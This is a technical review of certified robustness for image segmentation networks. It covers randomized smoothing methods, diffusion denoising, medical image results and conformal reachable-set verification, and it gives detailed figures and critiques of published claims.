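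Pascal Context, with its 59 classes and more varied scenes, is much harder. At full scale, the normal network has an accuracy of 0.77 and an mIoU of 0.42. Training with noise lowers these to 0.53 and 0.18, although Fischer and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for this dataset. At a radius of 0.17, the certified segmentation is poor, with an accuracy of 0.55, an mIoU of 0.22 and 22% abstentions.

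Certifying three-dimensional point clouds requires more samples. Fischer and colleagues certified a network that labels the parts of an object, such as the legs of a chair, from 2,048 points on its surface. With 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, their best network reached 78% accuracy and abstained on 16% of points, compared with 91% accuracy for a network trained normally. Noise affects point clouds differently, because a point that moves far enough may really belong to another part. They also certified 69% accuracy against rotations of up to 0.085 radians, about 5 degrees.

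### Why the network needs noise training

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that networks are trained with noise because ordinary networks are not robust to Gaussian noise, so smoothed classifiers built from them tend to perform poorly. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in segmentation in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*. They ran SegCertify on an HRNet trained only on clean images. At full scale and $\sigma = 0.25$, its certified accuracy on Cityscapes was 0.18 and its mIoU was 0.01.

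The abstention rate in that experiment was only 8%. If 18% of the pixels are certified and correct and the network abstains on 8%, then roughly three quarters are certified with the wrong label. (The figure is rough because the abstention rate seems to include some pixels that Cityscapes doesn't score.) A network that sees too much noise may give large areas the same wrong class on almost every noisy copy, and those consistent votes can be enough to certify the wrong label. A low abstention rate therefore means little without the accuracy.

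The same thing happens when the noise is stronger than the noise used in training. At full scale, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced the certified accuracy of the noise-trained network from 0.88 to 0.34. At half scale, the same change lowered it by only two points. Shrinking an image averages out part of the noise, so noise of 0.5 falls to about 0.25 at half scale, the level the network trained on. The theorem still applies to the full-size image because shrinking and enlarging are part of the base network.

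Shrinking the image also removes detail. At a quarter of the original height and width, even the normally trained network has an mIoU of only 0.60, and the certified mIoU is about 0.43 at all three noise levels that Fischer and colleagues tried. Full scale is best for light noise and half scale for heavier noise. Averaging the predictions from six scales and their mirror images took 1,041 seconds per image and gave an mIoU of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 from full scale alone.

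#### More noise or a higher threshold

The radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, so there are two ways to increase it. Raising the noise costs accuracy, and raising the threshold costs more noisy copies. Anani and colleagues reran SegCertify on 200 Cityscapes images, and their figures allow a comparison of the two:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Threshold | Copies | Radius | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
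| 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 12% |

Compared with doubling the noise, the higher threshold gives a larger radius and twice the accuracy but needs five times as many runs. It works because most pixels in a street scene keep their class on nearly every noisy copy. Fischer and colleagues combined a high threshold, heavy noise and a quarter-scale network to reach a radius of 0.82, with an accuracy of 0.77, an mIoU of 0.38 and 20% abstentions. This took 230 seconds per image.

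Better training can recover some of the loss. Fischer and colleagues tried consistency training, which penalizes a network for giving different predictions for different noisy copies of the same image. They applied a penalty designed for image classifiers to every pixel and averaged the results. At full scale and a radius of 0.17, this raised certified mIoU from 0.59 to 0.63 and left accuracy at 0.88. At half scale it raised mIoU from 0.54 to 0.57, and at quarter scale the scores were mostly slightly worse. They did not otherwise adapt the method to segmentation, so there may be more to gain.

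#### Where the time goes

An image takes 76 seconds at half scale, and about 30 of those go to computing p-values. Most of that time looks avoidable, because with 100 copies a pixel's count is a whole number from 0 to 100. A program could compute the 101 possible p-values once and look them up for all two million pixels. Holm's correction takes about 0.1 seconds.

The 110 runs of the network take the other 45 seconds or so, at about 0.4 seconds each on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. Newer hardware would shorten each run but not reduce the number of runs. Massena and colleagues conclude that smoothing is currently unusable in systems that need a prediction in less than a second.

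### Where abstentions fall

Fischer and colleagues observed that their network abstains mostly at class boundaries and in areas that it labels wrongly or that the benchmark ignores, such as the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. Anani and colleagues counted abstentions at boundary pixels and elsewhere on the first 100 images of each of four datasets: Cityscapes, Pascal Context, ACDC (street scenes in adverse conditions) and COCO-Stuff-10K (everyday photographs labeled with 171 classes).

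| Dataset | SegCertify, boundary pixels | SegCertify, other pixels | SegCertify, all pixels | AdaptiveCertify, all pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| ACDC | 35.0% | 20.2% | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Pascal Context | 26.8% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 26.4% | 20.5% | 21.7% | 14.2% |

On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstains on boundary pixels nearly four times as often as on other pixels. Judging by the abstention rates, boundary pixels make up only about 15% of the image, so they account for about 40% of the abstentions. On ACDC they account for less than a fifth. On the harder datasets, SegCertify also abstains on a fifth of the pixels inside objects and open areas, and sharper boundaries would not reduce those abstentions.

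Abstention rates also vary by class. On COCO-Stuff, AdaptiveCertify's certified share of toaster pixels was 65 percentage points higher than SegCertify's, so SegCertify must have abstained on at least 65% of them. Across all classes, SegCertify abstained on 21.7% of pixels on average.

The correction for multiple tests causes few of the abstentions. When Fischer and colleagues replaced Holm's procedure with Bonferroni's, abstentions on Cityscapes rose by at most 0.3 points at any single scale and 1.7 points with several scales combined. Nothing changed on Pascal Context. They attribute this to most pixels' true shares being far from the threshold, so that a slightly stricter test rarely changes the result.

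### Coarser labels and what they are worth

When a pixel's votes are split between related classes, Anani and colleagues' AdaptiveCertify certifies it as a broader class, such as "human" or "vehicle", instead of abstaining. It abstained less than SegCertify on every dataset and at every noise level they tested. This follows from the algorithm's construction, since the votes for a broader class include the votes for each of its members.

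Ordinary certified accuracy is a poor score for this method, because a network could reach 100% by giving every pixel the label "everything". Anani and colleagues therefore define the certified information gain, or CIG. A pixel whose certified label $v$ is correct earns

$$1 - \frac{\log G(v)}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

where $G(v)$ is the number of fine classes that the label covers and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of fine classes in the dataset. Wrong and missing labels earn nothing, and the CIG of an image is the average over its pixels. With only fine labels, it equals certified accuracy.

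On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, a pixel correctly labeled "person" scores 1. A correct "human" label, which covers person and rider, scores about 0.76, and a correct label covering eight classes would score 0.29. If 90% of an image's pixels have correct fine labels, 6% are correctly labeled "human" and 4% are left blank, the CIG is 0.946.

By this measure the gain is small. On the 100 images in the table above, the CIG rose from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff, although abstentions on COCO-Stuff fell by 7.5 points. The two measures differ more with heavier noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 26% to 15%, while the CIG rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. The 11 points of newly labeled pixels must be mostly wrong or very coarse, and the CIG doesn't distinguish between the two. Anani and colleagues also chose the algorithm's settings for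 each dataset by searching for the highest CIG, which favours their method on the score they report.

The score reflects how many classes are merged but not which ones, so merging rider and person lowers it as much as merging road and pavement. The reduction also depends on the total number of classes. Merging two classes loses 24% of a pixel's value on Cityscapes and 13% on COCO-Stuff. For a given application, it may be more sensible to decide in advance which mergers are acceptable and then measure ordinary certified accuracy on the merged classes.

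### Removing the noise before segmentation

Training with noise lowers mIoU so much that it would be better to avoid it. Laousy and colleagues leave the segmentation network unchanged and first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. Their method, DenoiseCertify, applies an idea from image classification.

A diffusion model expects an image at a known stage of noisiness. At stage $t$, it expects the clean image multiplied by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ plus noise with variance $1-\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. DenoiseCertify adds the usual smoothing noise and finds the stage with the same ratio of noise to image,

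$$\frac{1-\beta_t}{\beta_t} = \sigma^2.$$

The method multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and passes the result to the segmentation network. SegCertify then counts the votes as before. The certificate needs no new proof because the denoiser becomes part of the base network.

Laousy and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters that had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and had never seen street scenes. They tested it with HRNet and with ViT-Adapter, a vision transformer for segmentation with about 570 million parameters. A transformer relates all parts of an image to each other through attention layers, and this one had trained only on clean images. The table sets their certified mIoU beside that of SegCertify on the same 100 images from each dataset, with 100 copies and a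 threshold of 0.75 throughout:

| Method | Cityscapes, radius 0.17 | Cityscapes, radius 0.34 | Pascal Context, radius 0.17 | Pascal Context, radius 0.34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SegCertify, noise-trained HRNet, full scale | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| SegCertify, noise-trained HRNet, half scale | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Denoiser, normal HRNet, half scale | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
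| Denoiser, normal transformer, full scale | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Laousy and colleagues report an average improvement of 21 points of accuracy and 14 points of mIoU over earlier methods. These averages match a comparison of the transformer with full-scale SegCertify over three noise levels, up to $\sigma = 1$. At the two higher levels, the full-scale HRNet collapses because it faces much more noise than it was trained on. SegCertify's half-scale results from 2021 beat the denoiser by a wide margin on Cityscapes at both radii. At quarter scale, the noise-trained network has an mIoU of 0.38 at a radius of 0.82, while the denoiser with the transformer has only 0.15 even at the smaller radius of 0.67. The claim of a new state of the art therefore doesn't hold on street scenes, where shrinking the image takes less computation and gives better results.

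Resolution is probably the main reason. The denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so a Cityscapes image loses 31 of every 32 pixels before denoising and is enlarged afterwards, which erases distant pedestrians and traffic signs. A Pascal Context image of 480 by 480 loses about 70% of its pixels. Laousy and colleagues call the denoiser's image size the main limitation of their method. They found that HRNet did best on Cityscapes when it ran at quarter scale, close to the denoiser's resolution.

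On Pascal Context the improvement is large, but most of it seems to come from the transformer. The denoiser with an ordinary HRNet has a certified mIoU of 0.23, almost the same as SegCertify's 0.22. The transformer segments clean images much better, with an mIoU of 0.58, and its certified mIoU is still 0.48 at a radius of 0.17. The denoiser makes it possible to use such a network without retraining its hundreds of millions of parameters on noisy images.

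Repeating the denoising step lowered accuracy. At $\sigma = 1$, running every step takes 258 calls to the diffusion model for each noisy copy, and it reduced the mIoU on Cityscapes from 0.15 to 0.06. With so many steps, the model starts to generate a new image instead of restoring the original. In one example, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared from the scene. Single-step denoising is also fast enough to be practical, increasing the time to certify a full-scale Cityscapes image with HRNet from 93 to 131 seconds.

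### Medical images

The same group, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, applied the method to medical images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). They used the same ImageNet denoiser on three sets of chest X-rays, one of skin lesions and one of colonoscopy images. They scored results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the annotation, divided by the sum of their sizes. Dice is always at least as high as IoU.

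The table shows Dice scores for ResUNet++, a variant of the U-Net, on a set of 247 X-rays, of which a fifth served as test images:

| Structure | Trained normally, run once | SegCertify, radius 0.17 | Denoiser, radius 0.17 | Denoiser, radius 0.34 | Denoiser, radius 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
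| Clavicles | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Results for the lungs and heart decline very little, but those for the thin clavicles become almost useless at the largest radius. Laousy and colleagues suggest that denoising erases fine details. Each boundary pixel also makes up a much larger share of a thin bone than of a lung. Doctors often need segmentation most for small structures, so good averages over large organs are weak evidence of clinical value.

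On lungs, SegCertify is slightly better than the denoiser at a radius of 0.17 but much worse at larger radii, scoring 0.07 at 0.67. On skin lesions, its Dice score falls from 0.79 to 0.41 to 0 over the three radii, while the denoiser's falls only from 0.85 to 0.77. But SegCertify's network was trained only with $\sigma = 0.25$, and the largest radius uses $\sigma = 1$, so a network trained at the higher noise level would be a fairer baseline.

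For a small radius, training the network on noisy images is an alternative to the denoiser that takes less computation, but the network then works worse on clean images than on noisy ones. The noise-trained ResUNet++ scored 0.91 on the lungs in a single run on clean X-rays, compared with 0.96 for the certified vote. The same effect may be another reason why the certified mIoU in the Cityscapes experiments was sometimes higher than that of a single run.

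The denoiser works better with some networks than with others. On X-rays from Shenzhen, the lung score of a plain U-Net fell from 0.95 to 0.89 as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1. With the same images and denoiser, the score of DeepLabV2, an older convolutional network, fell from 0.80 to 0.04. Anyone relying on an unmodified network therefore has to test it with the denoiser.

### Collective certificates in practice

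The methods so far count certified pixels one by one. Localized smoothing is meant to prove that one perturbation can't damage all the vulnerable pixels together, by adding little noise near the pixel being classified and more noise far away. Schuchardt and colleagues compared it with SegCertify on 100 images from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with object labels, at half size. They used a U-Net with a small ResNet-18 as its first half.

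Schuchardt and colleagues started from a 2021 collective certificate that works only if each output depends on a fixed patch of the input. Most modern segmentation networks use the whole image, so to meet this condition the researchers cut each image into quarters and had the U-Net segment each one with the rest of the image set to zero. On this artificial network, the collective certificate gave the same mIoU as SegCertify and clearly larger certified radii.

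An ordinary U-Net can use the whole image to classify each pixel but relies mostly on nearby pixels. For this network, localized smoothing divided the image into 15 cells, each with its own noise distribution, and drew 10,240 noisy copies per cell. One setting with uniform noise had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24, while a localized setting had 52.4% and 0.25. Localized smoothing improved on SegCertify in both measures for all networks with an mIoU above 35.3%.

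The linear program that combines the pixels accounts for much of the certified radius. In one comparison, counting the localized certificates one by one proved nothing beyond a radius of 0.45, while solving the program extended the guarantee to 1.15. At such a radius, the guarantee is that some number of pixels keep their labels, but it doesn't identify which ones. That may be enough to bound how much of a segmentation map an attacker can spoil, but not to guarantee that a car's network still labels the road ahead as road.

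This comparison used 153,600 noisy images for localized smoothing, 15 times the 10,240 used for SegCertify. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave both methods the same total, SegCertify was better for most settings. Localized smoothing kept an advantage only for networks with an mIoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that a U-Net is local enough to benefit from localized smoothing, but not enough to make up for the extra sampling, and that the method is better suited to networks that label the nodes of a graph than to image segmentation networks.

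Smoothing is also slow. Massena and colleagues quote 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image for localized smoothing with a DeepLabV3 network, which they consider too slow to include in their speed comparison.

### The best certified scores so far

On Cityscapes, the highest certified mIoU in these experiments is 0.63 at a radius of 0.17, from the consistency-trained HRNetV2 at full scale, and 0.57 at a radius of 0.34, from the same training at half scale. An ordinary HRNetV2, which has no guarantee, reaches 0.81. On Pascal Context, the highest certified figures are 0.48 at 0.17 and 0.32 at 0.34, both from the transformer with a denoiser in front of it. The best certified results on Cityscapes date from 2021 and those on Pascal Context from 2023.

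SegCertify and localized smoothing appear to be the current smoothing methods for segmentation networks. They are the only two named in a review of robust segmentation by Massena and colleagues at the end of 2025. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which proposes certificates that take less computation but give weaker guarantees, still cites the 2021 SegCertify paper for the extension of smoothing to segmentation. Others have used the method outside segmentation. For example, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used it to certify maps of which pixels influenced a classifier. The 2023 transformer seems to be the largest segmentation network with smoothing certificates, and apparently none have been published for general-purpose models that segment any object a user points to.

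Nobody seems to have combined a strong transformer with a denoiser that works at the full resolution of a street scene, or trained such a transformer on noisy images. Either approach could plausibly beat 0.63, since the transformer did well on Pascal Context despite the blurred input.

Recent speedups have also come from image classification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces sampling by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the image. On two standard classification datasets, it certified images nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Adapting it to segmentation would mean approximating how noise affects the class scores of every pixel, which needs far more memory than doing so for a single label. If the tenfold speedup carried over, SegCertify would still need about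 8 seconds for a street scene.

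## Reachable sets estimated from samples

Star sets and bound propagation ran out of memory on segmentation networks of practical size, and smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies rather than the base network. The group at Vanderbilt University that builds NNV, the star-set verifier, now offers a method that picks altered images at random from the perturbation set, runs the base network on each, and builds a set around the outputs. This *conformal reachable set* contains the outputs for a stated share of further random picks, with a stated confidence. The method only runs the network forwards, so the type and number of layers affect only how long each run takes.

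The idea came from work on physical systems. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) treat the system as a black box, learn a model of it from recorded trajectories, and bound the model's error statistically. Hashemi and colleagues applied the approach to segmentation in their NeurIPS 2025 paper, and a follow-up from September 2025 replaced the step that scaled worst.

### A ranking argument

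The statistical tool is conformal inference, which rests on a fact about rankings. If we draw 99 numbers independently from one distribution and then draw a hundredth, the new number is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the first 99 is therefore exactly 95%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so we don't need to know it. In general, a new draw is no larger than the $\ell$-th smallest of $m$ earlier draws with probability $\ell/(m+1)$.

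Estimating reachable sets from samples suits neural networks because the distribution of their outputs is hard to describe, even when the input distribution is simple. The user chooses how to draw images from the perturbation set, such as uniformly at random, and the guarantee covers further images drawn the same way.

### One score for the whole map

Conformal inference ranks single numbers, but the CamVid network returns 8,294,400 logits for each image. Hashemi and colleagues therefore give each output one score, based on its most unusual logit.

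They start with a training batch of perturbed images. For each logit $k$, they compute the average $c_k$ over the batch and the largest deviation $s_k$ from that average. Then they draw a separate calibration batch of $m$ images and give each output $y$ the score

$$R = \max_k \frac{|y_k - c_k|}{s_k}.$$

A score of 1.5 means that some logit strayed one and a half times as far from its average as it ever did in training, and that no other logit did worse. Sorting the $m$ scores and keeping the one at rank $\ell$, written $R_\ell$, gives an interval for every logit:

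$$c_k - s_k R_\ell \ \le\ y_k\ \le\ c_k + s_k R_\ell.$$

Suppose a pixel's sky logit averages 0.68 in training and deviates from that by at most 0.04, while its tree logit averages 0.50 and deviates by at most 0.02. If $R_\ell$ is 1.5, sky lies between 0.62 and 0.74 and tree between 0.47 and 0.53. These intervals don't overlap, so the pixel is robust. If $R_\ell$ is 4, the intervals widen to 0.52 to 0.84 and 0.42 to 0.58, which overlap, so the pixel's status is unknown.

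A new output has a score of at most $R_\ell$ exactly when *all* its logits lie inside their intervals, so the two events have the same probability. That probability applies to the whole map at once, however strongly neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so no correction for multiple tests is necessary.

The alternative is to calibrate each logit separately with a Bonferroni correction. To keep the total chance of a miss at 0.1%, each of the 8.3 million CamVid logits could miss only about once in eight billion draws. Checking that rate would take about 66 billion samples, compared with 8,000 for the single score.

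The single score also saves memory. Storing 8,000 CamVid outputs in single precision would take 265 GB, but the verifier can compute each calibration output's score and then discard the output.

The calibration images must be drawn separately from the training images, for the same reason that SegCertify counts its votes on a second set of noisy copies. In the method of Hashemi and colleagues, the training images can come from any distribution, because $c_k$ and $s_k$ affect only the size and position of the intervals, and the calibration scores account for a poor choice of either.

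### Coverage and confidence

The 95% in the ranking example is an average over all possible calibration batches. A verifier has only one batch, and an unlucky one can produce a box that is too small. The guarantee therefore uses two probabilities. *Coverage* is the probability that a new random perturbation gives an output inside the box, and *confidence* is the probability that the calibration batch produces a box with at least the stated coverage.

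For the lung, retina and CamVid networks, Hashemi and colleagues draw 8,000 calibration images and keep the second-highest score (rank 7,999). They state a coverage of 0.999 with a confidence of 0.997.

Let $q$ be the score that a new draw exceeds with a probability of exactly 0.001. The box has too little coverage if $R_\ell$ is below $q$. Since $R_\ell$ is the second-highest score, this happens only if at most one of the 8,000 scores is above $q$. Each score is above $q$ with probability 0.001, independently of the others, so the probability of failure is

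$$0.999^{8000} + 8000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{7999} = 0.00033 + 0.00268 = 0.0030.$$

The confidence is therefore 0.997, as stated. For other ranks, the sum runs over every number of scores above $q$ from 0 to $m - \ell$. Hashemi and colleagues write this confidence with the beta cumulative distribution function, because the coverage of a box calibrated at rank $\ell$ follows a Beta$(\ell,\ m+1-\ell)$ distribution. At rank 7,999 of 8,000, the coverage averages 0.99975 with a standard deviation of 0.00018, so the guaranteed coverage of 0.999 is more than four standard deviations below the average.

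The one-level rule would accept a much lower rank. With 8,000 samples, rank 7,993 gives 0.999 coverage on average, but about 45% of calibration batches would produce a box with lower coverage.

The group's publications contain four settings. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a page of NNV's documentation, uses 100,000 samples as its example. The conference slides use 200,000, and the follow-up uses 921 for one large network on Cityscapes. The last two columns of the table come from the formula.

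| Samples | Rank kept | Coverage | Confidence as published | Confidence by the formula | Average misses per million draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 921 | 920 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.9990 | 2,169 |
| 8,000 | 7,999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.9970 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.9999 | over 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 199,998 | 0.9999 | over 0.999999 | 0.9999995 | 15 |

Three of the published confidence figures are right, but the one for 921 samples is too low. It should be 0.999, since $0.99^{921} + 921 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{920}$ is about 0.00098. A confidence of 0.997 would need only about 800 samples, while 920 is the smallest number that reaches 0.999. Hashemi and colleagues probably chose 921 to reach 0.999 and copied 0.997 from the other rows of their table. The mistake is harmless because it understates the guarantee.

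The confidence applies to each image separately. Each of the 200 test images in the experiments below has its own calibration batch and a 0.3% chance of having coverage below 0.999. The chance that at least one of them does is about 45%, although its coverage would most likely be only slightly lower than 0.999.

### Why the plain box is loose

The guarantee holds in any number of dimensions, but the box gets wider as the number of logits grows, because one score sets the width of every interval.

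If the training batch has 1,000 images, any one logit has roughly a one in a thousand chance of deviating further on a new image than it did in the whole batch. On average, about 8,300 of CamVid's 8.3 million logits will do so, and the most extreme of them determines the score. The verifier then multiplies every interval by this score, so one unstable logit at a kerb can make the intervals in the sky too wide to certify anything.

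Logits that barely moved in training can produce very large scores. To avoid dividing by zero, Hashemi and colleagues set the minimum $s_k$ to one hundred-thousandth of the average deviation. A logit at this minimum that shifts by the average amount on a calibration image gives a score of 100,000. Using the second-highest score instead of the highest excludes one such outlier but lowers the confidence from 0.9997 to 0.9970.

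The other source of looseness is the shape, since a box ignores any tendency of logits to rise and fall together.

### Predicting the output and boxing the error

The NeurIPS 2025 paper reduces both problems by first predicting the output with a simple model, called a surrogate. VeriVITAL describes four steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network $g$ to imitate the segmentation network $f$ on images from the perturbation set.
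2. Compute the reachable set of $g$ with star sets, which is possible because $g$ is small.
3. Measure the errors $f(x) - g(x)$ on the calibration images, and build a conformal box for the errors in the same way as before.
4. Add every point of the error box to every point of the star, an operation known as the Minkowski sum.

The coverage and confidence guarantees of the error box also hold for the combined set. The output of $g$ lies in the star for every permitted input, and the error lies in its box with the stated probability. Their sum, the output of $f$, therefore lies in the combined set with at least that probability. This holds even if $g$ approximates $f$ poorly, but the larger errors then make the set larger.

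For example, let a single coefficient $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 control the perturbation, and let a pixel's logits be $1 + 0.5\alpha$ for road and $0.8 + 0.5\alpha$ for car, each plus an irregular part of up to 0.02. Suppose an unstable logit elsewhere in the image raises $R_\ell$ to 3. The plain box multiplies the whole deviation by 3, so the road interval is $1 \pm 1.56$. With a surrogate that has learned the linear part, the method multiplies only the irregular part by 3, so the interval is $1 \pm (0.5 + 0.06)$, or $1 \pm 0.56$.

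The star also captures how the two logits move together. In the surrogate, road minus car is always 0.2, and the error boxes can reduce this difference by at most 0.12, so the label cannot change anywhere in the combined set. The published procedure instead projects the set onto each logit and compares the intervals, which here are 0.44 to 1.56 for road and 0.24 to 1.36 for car. These overlap, so the procedure marks the pixel unknown. Comparing the logits directly, as star-set verifiers can, would certify it.

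Even a small network is hard to train if it has millions of outputs, so the surrogate predicts only a short list of $N$ numbers that summarise the logits. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $N$ directions in which the sampled outputs vary the most, and the surrogate predicts the position along each one. Multiplying these positions by a matrix $A$, whose columns are the directions, gives approximate values for all the logits.

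A textbook version of PCA begins with the covariance matrix of the logits, which for CamVid would take 275 terabytes in single precision. Hashemi and colleagues use deflation instead. They find the direction $a$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} (a^\top z_j)^2,$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_t$ are the training outputs. They then subtract from each $z_j$ its component along $a$ and repeat the search on what remains. A CamVid direction takes only 33 MB, and gradient ascent finds it without ever forming the matrix. The search is safe in so many dimensions because the objective has no inferior peaks in which the ascent could get stuck.

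(With fewer samples than logits, the much smaller table of dot products between the samples yields the same directions, so deflation is not the only way around the covariance matrix.)

The surrogate takes the perturbation coefficients as input, which works well when there are few of them. An attack that changes 6% of the pixels of a CamVid image in all three colour channels has 124,416 coefficients, and even a linear model would need more than that many training images to determine its weights for a single output. NNV also failed on the small network when the perturbation covered many pixels. According to VeriVITAL, the method falls back to the plain box when the number of coefficients is very large.

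### Clipping to the sampled outputs

The follow-up removes the small network. Its surrogate is the segmentation network itself, followed by a *clipping block* that moves any unusual output to the nearest point of a fixed set. The fixed set is the convex hull of the training outputs, meaning all their weighted averages:

$$\mathrm{CH} = \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\, y^{train}_j \;:\; w_j \ge 0,\ \sum_j w_j = 1 \Big\}.$$

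The clipped output lies in the hull by construction, so the verifier can use the hull as the surrogate's reachable set without passing anything through a network. The number of perturbation coefficients no longer affects the difficulty of this step.

With a single logit, the hull is a range. Suppose the training outputs run from 0.60 to 0.75. A new output of 0.70 stays as it is and has an error of 0. An output of 0.77 moves to 0.75 and has an error of 0.02. If calibration gives 0.03 as a safe bound on the error, the reachable set is 0.57 to 0.78.

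In a small test, Hashemi and colleagues choose the point of the hull whose largest difference from the output in any coordinate is smallest. Finding it is a linear program with one weight per training output and two inequalities per coordinate. On the raw logits of a CamVid image that would mean 16.6 million inequalities, for each of the 8,000 calibration outputs. They therefore apply PCA first and clip the list of $N$ numbers:

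$$g(x) = A\;\mathrm{CLP}\big(A^\top f(x)\big),$$

where CLP is the clipping block. The error $f(x) - g(x)$ now has two parts, the detail that the $N$ directions miss and the distance that clipping moves the output. The conformal box covers both.

The small test used a classifier with 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The hull came from 4,000 outputs, and 10,000 further samples set the scales $s_k$ for the errors. The separate samples are probably necessary because the first 4,000 outputs lie in the hull, so their clipping errors are all zero. With 200,000 calibration samples and rank 199,998, both the clipped set and the plain box should miss 15 new outputs in a million on average. In a million new runs, the plain box missed 13 and the clipped set missed 12. Hashemi and colleagues plot both sets over these outputs and present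 the clipped set as more accurate.

The hull also makes pixels easy to label. A logit's lowest and highest values over the hull occur at its corners, so the verifier can find them by searching the $t$ training outputs, without solving any linear programs. The same is true of the difference between two logits. Bounding the difference between the road and car logits would therefore take little extra time and certify at least as many pixels as comparing their intervals, which is what the follow-up's algorithm does.

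### Lungs, retinas and streets

Hashemi and colleagues ran the clipping method on the three networks for which α,β-CROWN and NNV's star sets had run out of memory. All three runs used 8,000 calibration samples for a coverage of 0.999 with a confidence of 0.997. NNV's documentation lists shorter times for the same networks, but not which surrogate produced them. These times may come from the earlier method.

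| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Logits per image | Minutes per image, clipping | Minutes per image, NNV documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung X-rays | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 5.6 | 4 |
| OCTA-500 | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 9.8 | 3.75 |
| CamVid | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 18.3 | 9 |

The CamVid network has 90 times as many logits as the retinal one and takes about twice as long. Hashemi and colleagues say the time depends mainly on how long one run of the network takes and on the number of samples, and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation. The retinal network doesn't fit this explanation, since it takes longer than the lung network even though it is smaller and works on smaller images.

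The verifier must repeat the sampling for every image, which VeriVITAL identifies as the main computational burden. At 18.3 minutes per image, verifying 200 CamVid images takes 61 hours for a single perturbation size. This is acceptable for testing a network before use, but too slow for a car to run while driving.

NNV's documentation also lists a network with 6.8 million parameters for M2NIST, which took 5.4 minutes per image at a coverage of 0.9999. Star sets can verify smaller networks on this digit dataset, so it would be a good place to compare the sampled set with a deterministic one, but the documentation does not include that comparison.

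#### Two ways of perturbing the image

The follow-up measures the average robustness value, the percentage of pixels proved robust, over 200 test images from each dataset. One set of experiments perturbs the entire image within balls of increasing radius, using the $\ell_2$ norm for the X-rays and street scenes and the $\ell_\infty$ norm for the retinal scans. The other darkens an increasing number of randomly chosen bright pixels. The results are plotted as curves, with no table of values for later work to compare against.

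On CamVid the $\ell_2$ radii include 0.196 and 0.588. At the larger radius, an attacker can change a single value by 150 grey levels, or every value by about a tenth of a grey level. A perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball with two million dimensions nearly always spreads the change across the whole image.

The darkening attack is much more visible. Hashemi and colleagues fix the perturbation level at 5/255, which probably means that each chosen channel lies between 0 and 5 grey levels. The chosen pixels would then be nearly black in every permitted image. The set of permitted images excludes the original, so some pixels can be non-robust. The published examples darken 1% or 6% of the pixels in an image, up to 41,472 pixels on CamVid and 15,726 on the X-ray.

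On this reading, the reachable set is easier to estimate than one would expect from 124,416 coefficients. Blackening thousands of pixels can change the labels a great deal, but a single run of the network on the blackened image already shows most of that change. The reachable set only has to cover the variation that remains when each channel moves by five grey levels. A high robustness value under this attack would mainly show that black specks have little effect on the network's labels.

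#### How tight the sets are

To measure how loose their intervals are, Hashemi and colleagues took one CamVid image with 6% of its pixels darkened and ran the network on a million further perturbations, 125 times as many as they used for calibration. They compared the range of each logit over these runs with its computed interval. Summed over all logits, the observed ranges were 53% as wide as the intervals.

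Only about three outputs in a million fell outside the intervals. The guarantee allows 1,000 per million, and rank 7,999 of 8,000 would lead to 250 per million on average. A rate this low would be very unlikely if the intervals were calibrated exactly, so it is probably not due to luck. The guarantee applies to the hull with its error box. The intervals also contain combinations of logits that the hull excludes, so an output can be outside the reachable set and still inside every interval.

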